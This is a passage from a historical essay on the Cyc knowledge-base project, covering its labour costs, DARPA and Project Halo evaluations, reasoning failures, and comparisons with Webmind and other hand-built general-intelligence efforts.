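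The totals look worse for Lenat when split by period. Up to 1995, the staff produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Between 1995 and June 2001, they added 400,000 assertions in about 400 person-years, or about 1,000 per person-year. Taken at face value, these figures show that adding knowledge had become ten times slower.

The comparison is weak, though, because the early labour figure is probably too low. A person-century over eleven years means an average staff of about nine, but Lenat's article also mentions "dozens of knowledge enterers". The later figure is plausible, since 65 people working for six and a half years come to about 420 person-years.

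The counts are a bigger problem. By 1998 people had entered millions of assertions, and the staff had cut these to slightly under a million by removing some and generalising others. This improved the knowledge base but made the staff look less productive. The unit being counted had also changed around 1990, when the builders moved from frames to logic.

Totals also mix facts with rules. Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000), in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, wrote that there is no universal way to count axioms, because the number depends on the language and on the writer's style. They sorted statements by form into those that build the hierarchy, those without variables (which they called ground facts), and those with an "if... then". This scheme counts some general claims as ground facts, because Cyc can state in one assertion without variables that, for example, every animal of a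 certain kind has a mother. In 1998 fewer than 2 percent of Cyc's assertions were almanac facts about named things, so the million assertions it had then were mostly general knowledge. Later totals are comparable only if that share stayed about the same.

### A government test of fast knowledge entry

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a more direct test. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme ran from 1997 to 1999 with $34 million and more than 15 contractors. It aimed to let developers quickly build knowledge bases of about a million rules, partly by reusing existing knowledge.

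Two companies, Teknowledge and SAIC, led the competing teams. Teknowledge worked with Cycorp and the Kestrel Institute and built its system around the whole of Cyc. SAIC, a defence contractor, connected separate programs from SRI International, Stanford, MIT and others. Its team took only the upper part of Cyc's ontology, about 3,000 general terms, and in the first year SRI used only the terms' names and documentation.

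The main task was crisis management. The systems had to answer an intelligence analyst's questions about an invented conflict between Saudi Arabia and Iran, in which Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz. One question was what risks Iran would face in closing the strait. A good answer was economic sanctions, because the closure would break an international norm on freedom of the seas. The organisers generated questions from templates with slots for countries, actions and dates. The templates allowed billions of combinations, so nobody could prepare the answers one at a time.

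For the first year's questions, Teknowledge and Cycorp added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions to Cyc. This single application added as many assertions as Cyc had gained in an average year since 1984. However, collaborators supplied some of them and automated processes added others, and without the hours worked, the total does not show how much labor each assertion took.

In June 1998 the teams went through seven batches of roughly 110 questions. Experts graded more than 1,500 answers by hand, giving 0 to 3 points each for correctness, explanation, sources and the formal version of the question. After the first test batch, the teams had four days to improve their systems before answering the same questions again, along with a new batch. The organisers then changed the scenario and repeated the cycle.

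Both teams' scores rose after each four-day break, and the teams did about as well on new questions as on repeated ones. The knowledge they added was therefore useful beyond the questions they had seen. But scores rose both with and without a large knowledge base. SRI's part of the SAIC system held only about 3,000 axioms before the tests and 7,000 at the end.

Cyc's size may have helped more with coverage. Teknowledge's system answered more questions than SAIC's and got more right in every batch. In the first three test batches, the two systems earned full marks for correctness on about the same share of the questions they answered, roughly 60, 70 and 60 percent. Teknowledge led by about ten percentage points after the scenario changed, which is where broad knowledge ought to help. Neither system did well when graders looked at the lowest of the four marks for each answer, but Teknowledge's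 scored 2 or 3 about twice as often. The teams differed in software as well as in knowledge, so the scores cannot show how much of the lead came from Cyc.

### Bridges, minefields and convoys

Another task gives the clearest example of old knowledge making new knowledge easier to add. The systems had to work out how an enemy would repair or bypass a damaged bridge or tunnel, and how long it would take. Teknowledge built a planner on Cyc and needed the rule that using something as a device requires having control over it. Cyc's ontology already placed clearing rubble with a recovery vehicle, breaching a minefield with a mine plough and cutting into a riverbank with a bulldozer under one general kind of event, so a single assertion covered them all.

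This advantage did not produce the best results. Two of the four groups that entered, Teknowledge and the University of Edinburgh, built their planners in Cyc. Edinburgh answered the fewest problems but was quite accurate, while Teknowledge answered more with uneven accuracy. The strongest systems came from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), which attempted every problem, and George Mason University, which attempted fewer and made fewer errors. The evaluators judged that both worked at an expert level. Cyc had never supported a planner before, so some of its builders' effort went into new machinery.

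The two leading groups disagreed about the effect of growth. George Mason's knowledge base grew from 11,841 to 20,324 statements in two weeks, and its coverage of the subject rose from about 40 to 80 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. The George Mason researchers took this as a sign that a knowledge base could grow without becoming less accurate. The ISI group thought the task became much harder as coverage increased, because the parts of the subject affect one another. Adding mine clearing, for example, changes how a planner should think about fording a river. Skeptics had made a similar argument about Cyc, and two weeks' work on one military subject could not settle the question.

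The remaining task, identifying military sites and convoys from vehicle movements, provides little evidence about Cyc because Teknowledge ran out of time to connect the parts of its system. Three groups detected between 64 and 85 percent of 726 simulated convoys. For sites, their rates of correct or nearly correct identification were only 10 to 15 percent.

### How much another team could reuse

Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, studied reuse in the programme's first year. The rate of reuse is the fraction of the terms or axioms needed for a task that an existing knowledge base supplies. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much people used it.

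*Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) applied the same measure to SRI's work over two years. Cyc's upper ontology supplied 16 percent of the terms SRI needed for its final knowledge base. SRI's own first-year knowledge base supplied 21 percent, and the version from just before the final test supplied 62 percent. The gap was wider for the axioms the system used in its answers, with 8 percent coming from Cyc's ontology and 71 percent from the pre-test version.

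SRI's encoding of the question "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?" shows how reuse worked in practice. SRI added a class for ballistic missiles under Cyc's existing class for weapons, and a term for the Shah's reign. Cyc supplied the relations for who performs an action, what device they use and whether one thing starts after another ends. Even with these parts available, the published formal version is incomplete because it leaves out the condition "in wartime".

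Cyc's ontology did best on the most general subjects. It had every term SRI needed for time and for paths such as pipelines. Its spatial terms included a relation for bordering but not "eastern" or "western". Sixteen percent is a respectable share for an ontology not built with international crises in mind, but knowledge close to the task helped far more. This fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle better than the hope that a general foundation would make everything else easy to add.

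The study tested that hope only in part. The ontology SRI received contained no rules to reuse, and most of Cyc's million assertions played no part. The ratio k/n also leaves out the time SRI's staff spent translating the ontology, learning their way around it and deciding what to leave out. They kept 2,544 of its 16,434 axioms. When the SAIC team merged its members' work, SRI and Stanford had represented support for a terrorist attack in different ways, and they met to choose one. The researchers also noticed that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's.

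The most direct report on growth supports the skeptics' view. As SRI's class hierarchy grew, Chaudhri and colleagues found it "increasingly difficult to add new concepts to it". People put some classes too high in the hierarchy and left out links that others needed. Part of the difficulty was that combining concepts multiplied the number of classes. Supporting and opposing, combined with three kinds of attack, make six classes, and each further kind of attack adds two. SRI's knowledge base had only about 30,000 axioms at the end, a small fraction of Cyc's size.

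Chaudhri and colleagues blamed poor design and thought people could avoid the problem by defining compound concepts from simpler ones. Cyc already did some of this, and its microtheories should have made adding knowledge easier too. SRI's experience shows that adding knowledge can get harder as a knowledge base grows, but doesn't establish that it did in Cyc.

### Entry by subject experts

Adding knowledge might also become easier if people without training in logic could do it. SRI tried a simple version of this. Its researchers drew up a table with national interests on one side and kinds of international action on the other, and subject experts marked which actions affected which interests. Software could then turn each mark into axioms. The resulting answers averaged 2 points out of 3, and graders found them too general. When asked why a country would impose sanctions on an ally, the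 system gave reasons for imposing sanctions on any country. The experts could mark the table quickly, but handling cases like this one would have required more detailed knowledge than the table contained.

George Mason's program went further by generalising an expert's examples into rules. The expert showed it how to break a task into smaller ones and helped it find the reasons behind each example. A knowledge engineer still helped to build the ontology. The group's knowledge base grew rapidly in two weeks, which suggests that a good learning tool can speed up knowledge entry without a knowledge base of Cyc's size.

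DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, focused on having subject experts enter knowledge. Cycorp developed a knowledge-entry system called KRAKEN for it and put it through three annual evaluations. Lenat's prediction has a good chance of coming true with such a tool, because the software can use what Cyc already contains to suggest where a new concept belongs or to question an unlikely statement. But faster entry by experts would not confirm the prediction, since the improvement could come from a better interface. Evaluators would need to compare how long similar experts took using the same tool with a small knowledge base and with a large one.

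### Turing's estimate and the later totals

Alan Turing estimated the labour of programming a mind by hand in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so about 60 people working steadily for 50 years, or 3,000 person-years, might finish the job. Turing thought a faster method was desirable, and suggested building a simpler machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

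By 2002 Cyc had used a fifth of the labour Turing estimated, and 100 million assertions at its average rate would have taken about 13 times his figure. The comparison is loose because Turing counted digits of program and Lenat counted statements. Turing also assumed that "nothing went into the waste-paper basket", whereas Cyc's builders threw away or merged much of what they wrote, which was sensible but added to the labour.

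In 2001, one could fairly conclude from this evidence that a shared ontology saved people from redefining many terms, and that one general assertion could sometimes replace several. Nothing published by then showed that the effort of adding an assertion was falling, let alone by the factor of 60 that Lenat needed.

Later totals do show a fall in the cost per assertion. By 2025 Cyc had about 30 million assertions and had taken about 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Assertions cost an average of 40 dollars each up to 2002, but the 28.5 million added afterwards cost about 5 dollars each, which matches the estimate in later accounts of Cyc. A person-year cost about 100,000 dollars in both periods, so wages do not explain the fall. Output per person-year rose from 2,500 assertions to about 20,000, or one every six minutes.

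The two figures must describe different kinds of work. If a rule took 80 minutes to write, people could not have written most of the later assertions as individual rules at six minutes each. Many were probably simple facts, or came from other databases or automatic processes. The last public release of OpenCyc, in 2012, held about 2 million facts, mainly statements about which class belongs under which. Quick additions of this kind may be useful, and Cyc's existing ontology may have made them possible, but they do not show that common sense rules had become easier to write. Even at the later rate, the remaining 70 million assertions would take about 3,400 person-years, more than Turing had allowed for the whole job.

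## Whether Cyc could use what it had been told

More assertions would have helped Cyc only if it could use the ones it already had. Lenat thought it could, and during his years at MCC he told WIRED that the remaining task was to correct Cyc's "ignorance problem". One can test that diagnosis by examining the questions Cyc failed to answer. A failure fits the diagnosis if nobody had entered the necessary assertion, but if the knowledge base held everything needed, Cyc's representation or inference engine was at fault.

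Some of Cyc's well-known blunders are easy to classify. In April 2003, U.S. News & World Report described Cyc working out how terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam. One scenario involved 1,000 dolphins trained by al-Qaeda and carrying explosives. A few assertions about where dolphins live and what al-Qaeda could do would have ruled this out, so it looks like a gap in knowledge, like the melted statue.

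It is harder to tell whether an earlier mistake came from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Wallich reported in 1991 that Cyc had concluded that all human beings were friends of Doug Lenat, because everybody it knew about was. He suggested that a wider base of information might prevent such errors. It might, but Cyc had also reasoned badly by generalising from an unrepresentative sample.

### Pratt's visit in 1994

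Vaughan Pratt tried Cyc in a short session in 1994 and published a report on the session, along with a list of questions he had prepared. Hal Finney summarised the report in his June 2001 reply to Hanson on the Extropians list. He concluded that Cyc could find inconsistencies in data and connect databases, as long as its ontology covered the subject. Pratt's report also gives an English sentence that Cyc could translate into CycL: "A girl is on a white lounge chair."

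Cyc did much worse when the questions turned to everyday facts. Finney's summary allows a comparison of what it held with what it lacked:

| Cyc held | Cyc lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

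All four failures were gaps in knowledge. The case of bread takes two lines of simplified CycL:

```
(genls Bread Food)
(disjointWith Food Drink)
```

Cyc had the equivalent of the first line but not the second. With both, the inference engine could have concluded that bread is not a drink, just as it concluded that Luther's burning of the papal document was not a spatial thing. The second line would also have covered cheese and apples, though soup might have needed an exception. The first line does not imply the second, so a better inference engine would not have helped. Similarly, no inference engine could derive the planets' diameters from a ranking of the planets by size.

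Pratt complained in Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) that Cyc knew soup came in eight-ounce quantities but not "that you die without food". By Finney's account, Cyc had both halves of the reasoning and lacked only an assertion that people who go hungry for long enough starve.

These examples support Lenat's diagnosis better than Pratt's. Pratt told the magazine that Cyc's premise was wrong, and that researchers should work on computers' ability to reason and manipulate facts instead of stuffing them with knowledge. Lenat could have answered that Pratt's own example was a missing fact, but he instead accused researchers who took Pratt's approach of physics envy.

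The gaps were still embarrassing, because food and drink are common subjects and the project was ten years old. Finney also got the impression that only a few of Cyc's facts led to further conclusions, such as the step from "male" to "masculine", and that most "just existed statically", connected to other facts only because they mentioned the same concept. If that was typical, Cyc needed roughly one entry for each answer, and a million assertions were unlikely to answer the far larger number of questions Lenat hoped for. However, Finney was judging from someone else's account of a short session, which is a small sample of a knowledge base with hundreds of thousands of assertions.

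Pratt's prepared questions would have been a better test of reasoning. Shawn Stoffer, a student at the University of New Mexico, quoted several in a 2000 paper on Cyc. In one, Tom is 3 inches taller than Dick, who is 2 inches taller than Harry. Cyc would have had to work out how much taller Tom is than Harry, and say whether Tom could be taller than himself or shorter than Dick.

The question includes every fact needed about the three men. If their heights are t, d and h, then t = d + 3 and d = h + 2, so t = h + 5. The other two answers follow from general rules: nobody is taller than himself, and two people cannot each be taller than the other. If Cyc had contained those rules and still answered wrongly, the fault would have been in its inference.

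Pratt never asked Cyc these questions, so the session tested mainly what Cyc contained. The questions might have distinguished missing knowledge from poor reasoning. Finney wrote that they were obviously far beyond what anyone could expect of Cyc. Pratt remarked at the end of his report that he had set his expectations too high.

Finney estimated that the knowledge base held about half a million assertions at the time of the visit, half the number Lenat gave the following year. The staff had recently removed redundancies, which cut it to a quarter of its former size. By the time Finney wrote, it had roughly tripled, to 1.4 million assertions, but he doubted that this had made a qualitative difference, because Cyc's coverage in 1994 had seemed less than a third of what Lenat's reports had led Pratt to expect. He did not think Cyc's success in the Pentagon's 1998 test removed this doubt. Cycorp's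 staff had entered the material specially for that test, so it showed that Cyc could combine facts on a prepared subject but was little evidence of common sense.

### Answers that took too long

Cyc's designers had given up completeness, but they kept a general inference engine as a last resort for questions that none of the specialised modules could handle. In a 2022 talk, Lenat said that by 2007 this engine was so slow that Cyc worked faster with it switched off. Cycorp stopped using it in 2010.

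From then on, Cyc could reach a conclusion only if its specialised modules could together derive it. In 2007 it had 1,097 modules, four programs that chose among them, and one program that controlled the whole process. A user could also adjust more than 150 settings for each query, such as the time limit and the number of steps to search backwards from the question. The staff found that six combinations of settings were enough for nearly all the queries they tried. That made Cyc easier to operate, but it also means that under the wrong settings Cyc could fail to find an answer even when it held the material for one. Dreyfus had expected this kind of trouble, although Cycorp reduced it by using the modules.

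When Cyc ran out of time on a problem, the staff asked a human expert how to solve it and added the expert's shortcuts, sometimes as a new module. Lenat and Feigenbaum had classed strategies for choosing among inferences as knowledge, so they could treat even a timeout as a gap in Cyc's knowledge. But if every missing shortcut counts as missing knowledge, no failure could be evidence against Lenat's diagnosis that Cyc failed because it lacked knowledge.

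Their 1987 claim that researchers already understood reasoning well enough was more definite. Cyc grew from two specialised representations in 1986 to more than a thousand modules in 2007. This growth counts against their claim because it shows how much work on reasoning remained.

### From English to CycL

Lenat expected Cyc to learn by reading, so translating English into CycL should have shown how common sense was useful. Lenat (1995) gave an example of translation into Japanese. In the English sentence, Mary pours water into a kettle and, once it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so the translator must use the word for cold water first and the word for hot water second. Anyone who knows about kettles can choose the right words, but the grammar of the English sentence doesn't help.

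Guha and Lenat, two of Cyc's developers, wrote in July 1994 that its syntax module could properly handle about 75 percent of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of USA Today. If Cyc knew all the proper nouns in a sentence, its semantics module could usually translate it too, and they thought these translations were as good as those their staff wrote by hand. In 2006 Cycorp described a system that searched for text, translated it into CycL and checked the results against the knowledge base. Human reviewers found about 50 percent of the resulting sentences correct.

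These figures don't mean that Cyc had become worse at English, because they measure different things. The 75 percent refers to sentences whose grammar the program could analyse, and the 50 percent to finished statements whose content people judged to be right. A program could pass the first test on Mary's kettle without identifying which water was hot. The earlier test also used whatever the newspaper printed, whereas the later system chose its own text and had already discarded results that failed its checks.

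The 1994 claim about the semantics module is closer to the later measure but vague. If the module handled "most" of the 75 percent, its success rate could have been anywhere from about 38 to 75 percent. The claim also applied only to sentences whose proper nouns Cyc already knew, and newspapers contain many new names.

A system that is right half the time can save people some typing, but it can't learn by reading unsupervised. If its errors are independent, a conclusion drawn from two of its statements has both premises right only a quarter of the time. Someone therefore had to check each statement, which was the work that having the system read was supposed to replace.

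The few translations that Cycorp published were also too easy to show whether Cyc's common-sense assertions helped. Two from 2006 were "Bill Clinton sleeps" and "An AI researcher is a kind of computer scientist." Lenat had argued for years that resolving pronouns, metaphors and ambiguity required common sense, but neither sentence contains a pronoun, a metaphor or much ambiguity.

Later statements make it harder to blame the language problem on missing common sense. In 2015 Lenat said that the knowledge pump was 95 percent primed. Yet his last paper, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023, describes people still checking each new assertion by hand. If Lenat's estimate was right, the obstacle was probably how Cyc processed language rather than a shortage of common sense. Otherwise, after three decades of work, he still could not tell how much knowledge reading required.

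### A chemistry examination

Project Halo tested reasoning without requiring the programs to understand English. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, sponsored the project. It wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer new questions about it. The work began with a six-month pilot to find out how well existing systems could do this (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004, *Project Halo*).

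Teams from Cycorp, SRI and the German company Ontoprise each encoded the same 70 pages of material from the Advanced Placement chemistry syllabus, a first-year college course that American students take in high school. The teams then translated questions they had not seen before into formal language for their systems to answer, and the organisers assessed how faithful the translations were. Three chemistry experts marked the answers and, separately, the explanations that the systems produced.

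The systems answered between 30 and 50 percent of the questions correctly. A presentation about the project, *knowledge representation in practice*, rated the best of them at roughly 3 on the examination's five-point scale, for a "very restricted syllabus". Friedland and colleagues considered the results comparable to the median human candidate's and were highly optimistic about the next phase. The group included Vulcan's owner and members of all three teams, so their enthusiasm deserves a little caution.

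The presentation identified two problems specific to Cyc, "answer justification and question focus", meaning that Cyc had difficulty explaining its answers and keeping to the question. A correct derivation can easily be a bad explanation, because it contains many steps that a chemist would consider too obvious to mention. To leave them out, a program has to judge what the reader already knows and wants to find out. This looks more like the difficulty with relevance that Dreyfus described than a shortage of chemical facts. But the presentation's brief verdict doesn't show how many marks Cyc lost for this reason, or how many it lost because its staff had encoded something wrongly or left it out.

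Halo is better evidence about reasoning than Pratt's visit, because the teams had entered the knowledge that the questions required, so ignorance of everyday life is unlikely to explain most of the wrong answers. Halo also gives little sign that Cyc's general knowledge was an advantage. SRI and Ontoprise had far fewer than a million common-sense assertions, and their systems scored in the same range. Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle would predict this for a narrow technical subject, where specialised knowledge matters most. Lenat could therefore accept the result and still hold that broad knowledge helps when something unexpected happens, which the examination did not test.

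### What customers used Cyc for

By 2002 several organisations had paid for work with Cyc, and about 25 million of the project's 60 million dollars had come from the military. Outsiders knew little about most of the applications. BusinessWeek had listed IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation and United Healthcare as customers in 1997, but their purposes remain unclear. A few uses are better known:

- **Web search.** Lycos used Cyc until 2001 to work out which meaning of an ambiguous search term a user had in mind.
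- **Data cleaning.** The Defense Department and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline used Cyc to clean up data. In the drug company's case, this probably meant managing a large thesaurus of medical and chemical terms.
- **Network security.** CycSecure, which reached its first test version in 2002, looked for weaknesses in computer networks.

Most of this work needed little common sense. A thesaurus needs synonyms and a good hierarchy, which Cyc's ontology could provide. A search engine can work fairly well with a list of each word's meanings. CycSecure depended on specialised facts about software and attack methods.

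Common sense is more useful in data cleaning. A program with the rule that parents are older than their children can flag a record in which a mother is younger than her son. But a programmer can add that check to an ordinary database in a few minutes. Cyc would be worth its cost only if the errors were so varied that nobody could list the checks in advance, and no customer published a comparison showing that they were.

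Guha and Lenat had expected such uses. In their 1993 reply to reviewers, they wrote that Cyc's most promising short-term applications were "relatively 'mundane'" ones, such as smarter spreadsheets, better access to several databases and targeted marketing. The sales therefore do not show that Cyc was incapable of more. Nor do they show that it had common sense, only that customers found some of its technology useful.

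A prototype that Lenat described in 1995 came closer to the project's goal. When someone asked for a picture of "an adventurous man", Cyc found one of a man climbing a rock. A program that only matched words would have missed it, because the connection depends on knowing that rock climbing is dangerous and that adventurous people seek out danger. Cyc used general knowledge to reach this answer, although it worked from descriptions of the pictures and did not recognise anything in them. The developers also chose the demonstration, so it does not show how often such searches succeeded.

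In 2019 Lenat gave a more impressive figure for a medical project. Cycorp had worked with the Cleveland Clinic from 2007 on a system that answered researchers' questions about heart surgery patients. Lenat said that the staff had added about 120,000 assertions for it, but that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used in its answers had already been in the knowledge base.

That is substantial reuse, but it is hard to tell how much of it was useful common sense. A single derivation can pass through many general assertions, such as "all events are situations". Each counts as reused knowledge, even if a simpler program could answer the question without it. A better test would have been to remove the older assertions that weren't about medicine and count how many questions Cyc could no longer answer.

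### The missing public evaluation

Outsiders could not easily run such tests themselves. In a public Usenet discussion group in August 1994, Phil Goetz of the University at Buffalo explained that Cyc was free, but only to people who signed a nondisclosure agreement (Goetz and Sandvik, 1994). He had asked MCC about using it for interactive fiction seven months earlier and had never received the forms it promised. People who wanted to know more could read the *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996), which David Whitten compiled with help from other people on the internet.

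Few people examined Cyc. In 1996 Kavi Mahesh, Sergei Nirenburg, Jim Cowie and David Farwell of New Mexico State University wrote *An Assessment of CYC for Natural Language Processing*. They had relevant experience but also had a stake in the question, since members of the group were building their own ontology for machine translation.

As of 2001, Finney had found no evidence that Cycorp had invited any outsider after Pratt to examine Cyc. He thought it a bad sign that the company had not asked Pratt back to see how much the system had improved. Hanson had suggested that if Pratt wanted more objective measures of progress, he should create them himself. But Pratt had already brought his own questions in 1994. He needed access to Cyc, and Cyc needed to know enough to make the questions worth asking.

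Even if OpenCyc had appeared on time, testing it would have shown little about whether Cyc could use what it had been told. According to Stanford Magazine, the planned release had about 60,000 assertions and 5,000 concepts, or roughly 4 percent of Cyc's assertions. If it had failed a test, Cycorp could reasonably have said that the missing knowledge was in the other 96 percent.

ResearchCyc, a much larger version for researchers, was more suitable. In *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, Cox (2005) investigated whether it could help a Stanford program decide if one piece of text supported another. He thought the crucial question was how often ResearchCyc held enough information to complete the necessary inference. Answering that comes close to separating missing knowledge from poor reasoning, but researchers could not begin this kind of work until two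 decades after the project started.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Marcus reviewed research on common sense in Communications of the ACM in 2015. They found that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained, what it could do and where it failed, although several organisations had evaluated it privately. Davis and Marcus could not tell how much of Cyc concerned common sense and how much concerned specialised subjects such as medicine or terrorism. Cycorp had published few specific examples of Cyc reasoning with common sense. Davis and Marcus made these criticisms even though both were sympathetic to symbolic AI.

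The secrecy weakened everyone's account of Cyc. Lenat blamed its failures on ignorance without publishing a representative list of them. Copeland had found faults in the design documents but could not show how often they caused wrong answers. Yudkowsky used renamed symbols to argue about what assertions could mean in principle, and did not predict how many questions Cyc would get wrong. Pratt had used the system, but only briefly.

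Cycorp could have tested at any time whether Cyc's failures came from missing knowledge or from an inability to use what it had been told. To settle the question, its staff could have taken a few hundred everyday questions from an outsider, recorded which ones Cyc missed, and checked whether the knowledge base already implied the answers. If nearly all the failures had come from missing knowledge, publishing the results would have been an effective reply to the skeptics. The lack of such a study is only weak evidence that the results would have been less flattering, because Cycorp was a company with clients to protect and little to gain from academic approval.

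## What Cyc's failure implied for other ways of building general intelligence

Without a study of that kind, people judging Cyc around 2000 had little evidence beyond the outcome. After 16 years of work, Cyc had over a million assertions but no general intelligence. Skeptics took this as evidence against every attempt to build a mind by hand, but people making such attempts thought it counted only against Cyc.

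### From one project to a class

When success is unlikely anyway, a single failure is weak evidence about the next attempt. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough measure of how much one failure should count. It treats similar projects as sharing one unknown chance of success, and if s of the first n succeed, it gives the next one a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2). That chance is 1/2 before any attempts and 1/3 after one failure, which is a large drop, but nobody thought that a plan for general intelligence started with even odds. Suppose someone starts at 10 percent, the lower end of the odds Lenat originally gave Cyc, and holds that estimate as firmly as if they had seen one success in ten attempts. One more failure lowers it to one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

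Both calculations assume that the next project resembles Cyc in whatever made Cyc fail. The builders denied exactly that, so it is fairer to give their view a row of its own. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody in the dispute proposed them:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no general intelligence by 2000 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-building cannot work at a feasible cost (skeptics) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.43 |
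| Cyc's method works with more knowledge (Lenat) | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Another hand-designed architecture would work (builders) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.43 |

Each posterior is the prior times the chance in the next column, divided by the sum of those products, which is 2.3/3. The builders' row gets a 1 because nobody had finished such an architecture by 2000. Skeptics and builders have equal posteriors because their priors were equal and both expected Cyc to fail. If their priors had been unequal, the ratio between them would still not have changed. Cyc's record could therefore move people away from Lenat's view, but it gave them no reason to prefer either the skeptics' or the builders' view over the other.

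Even the drop in Lenat's row depends on a debatable number, the 0.3. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum expected about a decade of hand entry followed by about a decade of learning from language, ending in 2007. Someone who believed that schedule would not have expected general intelligence by 2000. If the 0.3 becomes 0.8, the posteriors are 0.36, 0.29 and 0.36, and the probability of Lenat's view falls very little. His 1989 forecast is a better test, because it predicted that Cyc would learn mostly by itself from about the end of 1994, and that date had passed. That failure might justify a figure as low as 0.3. But it is more direct evidence against the schedule than against the method, and a person could still think that the method worked but needed 30 years.

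The skeptics' row would also include anyone who thought hand-building was hopeless but still expected a machine to become intelligent by learning nearly everything from examples. Dreyfus had pointed to neural networks as an alternative in 1992, although he did not predict that they would succeed.

### What would have changed their minds

Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that AI makes progress through experiments that can prove the experimenters wrong. Lenat predicted the size at which Cyc should start to learn by reading. When Cyc reached one such size and had not started, he raised the target, from a million statements to tens of millions and then to 100 million. He never named a size at which he would give up the method.

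In 2016, Cycorp began to sell Cyc more widely through a new company, Lucid. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what was left to add belonged to particular fields, such as finance or oncology. Yet Cyc still did not learn by reading when he died in 2023. If its general knowledge was nearly complete, a shortage of it could no longer explain this failure. The later record is therefore much stronger evidence than anything available in 2000 against Lenat's hypothesis that enough general knowledge would let Cyc learn by reading.

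If Cyc had read unfamiliar stories and answered questions about them as well as a person does, it would have refuted skeptics such as Dreyfus. No failure of Cyc could have proved him wrong in the same way, so his position was safer than Lenat's, but this didn't make it any truer.

Builders also set dates. Yudkowsky had wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, and Goertzel's company scheduled its thinking machine for mid-2002. It is hard to refute a design that nobody finishes, and neither man said what he would conclude if the date passed.

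### Webmind and its successors

Webmind seriously tested the builders' hypothesis. The company had about 130 employees at its peak, 60 of them in Brazil. Its first paid employee was Pei Wang, whose reasoning system became part of the design. Goertzel told Webmind's story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), a week after the company closed.

He thought of a mind as a large population of small programs, or agents, that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. His 1994 prototype did little except use up the computer's memory. A Java version followed in 1997, and by 1999 it had separate modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. The modules were supposed to make up for each other's weaknesses. A process resembling a neural network found loose associations, which guided the reasoning. Another process produced new concepts by a kind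 of simulated evolution, and the reasoning module evaluated them.

Language was the biggest difficulty. The team first tried to have the system learn language by extracting patterns from texts, which "didn't work very well". They then brought in databases of grammatical rules written by linguists. Goertzel accepted hand-entered knowledge of this kind only if the system could revise it through its own learning, so the team had to design more mechanisms to make such revision possible. In 2001, a reader could reasonably have taken this account as support for Lenat, who had always argued that a program could not begin by learning from text.

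The team's answer was to teach the system like a child. "Baby Webmind" and its teachers would share a simple simulated world of files, directories and data streams. It would understand moving house by analogy with moving a file to another directory, and eating by analogy with breaking a text into parts. This was an attempt at grounding without a body, and it was more specific than most of the other builders' proposals. The team had not got it working when the company closed.

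Version 0.5 of Webmind, the first with all the modules, ran at the start of 2001. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach. It also had hundreds of parameters, which controlled such things as how speculative its inferences were and affected one another in complicated ways. Even a hundred parameters with two settings each allow about 10³⁰ combinations, and the slowness made it harder to run the many experiments needed to find good settings. Webmind had largely avoided Cyc's need for people to enter a million facts, but its designers faced a similar shortage of human effort for tuning its mechanisms.

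In its bankruptcy notice, Webmind Inc. blamed an overseas media firm that had withdrawn from a multimillion-dollar investment while arranging to wire the money. Goertzel called what remained a "¾ finished thinking machine". The company did lack money, but the fraction is hard to credit, because nobody can say how much of a machine is complete before some version of it has worked. By his own account, Goertzel had thought in 1999 that real intelligence was just around the corner, before the team decided to rewrite the core of the system. He thought so again at the end of 2000, before version 0.5 proved too slow.

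At most about half of the AI staff carried on as the Real AI Institute, a nonprofit that asked for $500,000 in donations. They began rewriting the program in C and Java, rebuilt about a third of its core in two months, and expected to launch a baby mind on their website by the end of March 2002. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, Goertzel (2001) sought investors for a firm that would use Webmind's technology to analyse gene and protein data. Novamente came next, and in 2008 some of its code became the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project. Goertzel still leads the OpenCog Foundation, according to organism.earth's *Ben Goertzel*. Neither Novamente nor OpenCog has become generally intelligent.

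The Singularity Institute never carried out its plans to build a seed AI, so they failed in a different sense from Cyc or Webmind. Yudkowsky came to believe that a self-improving machine with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe, and the institute turned to theoretical work on how to prevent that. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

If a project like Webmind had a 50 percent chance of failing under the builders' hypothesis and was certain to fail under the other two, adding it to the illustrative table changes the posteriors to 0.56 for the skeptics, 0.17 for Lenat and 0.28 for the builders. Fifty percent is probably too low, because a company that ran out of money after three years would quite likely have failed even if its general approach was right. At 90 percent, the skeptics would be only slightly ahead of the builders. The two decades of successors that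 also fell short are stronger evidence, though they are not independent trials because they shared a founder and many ideas.

### Common sense from volunteers

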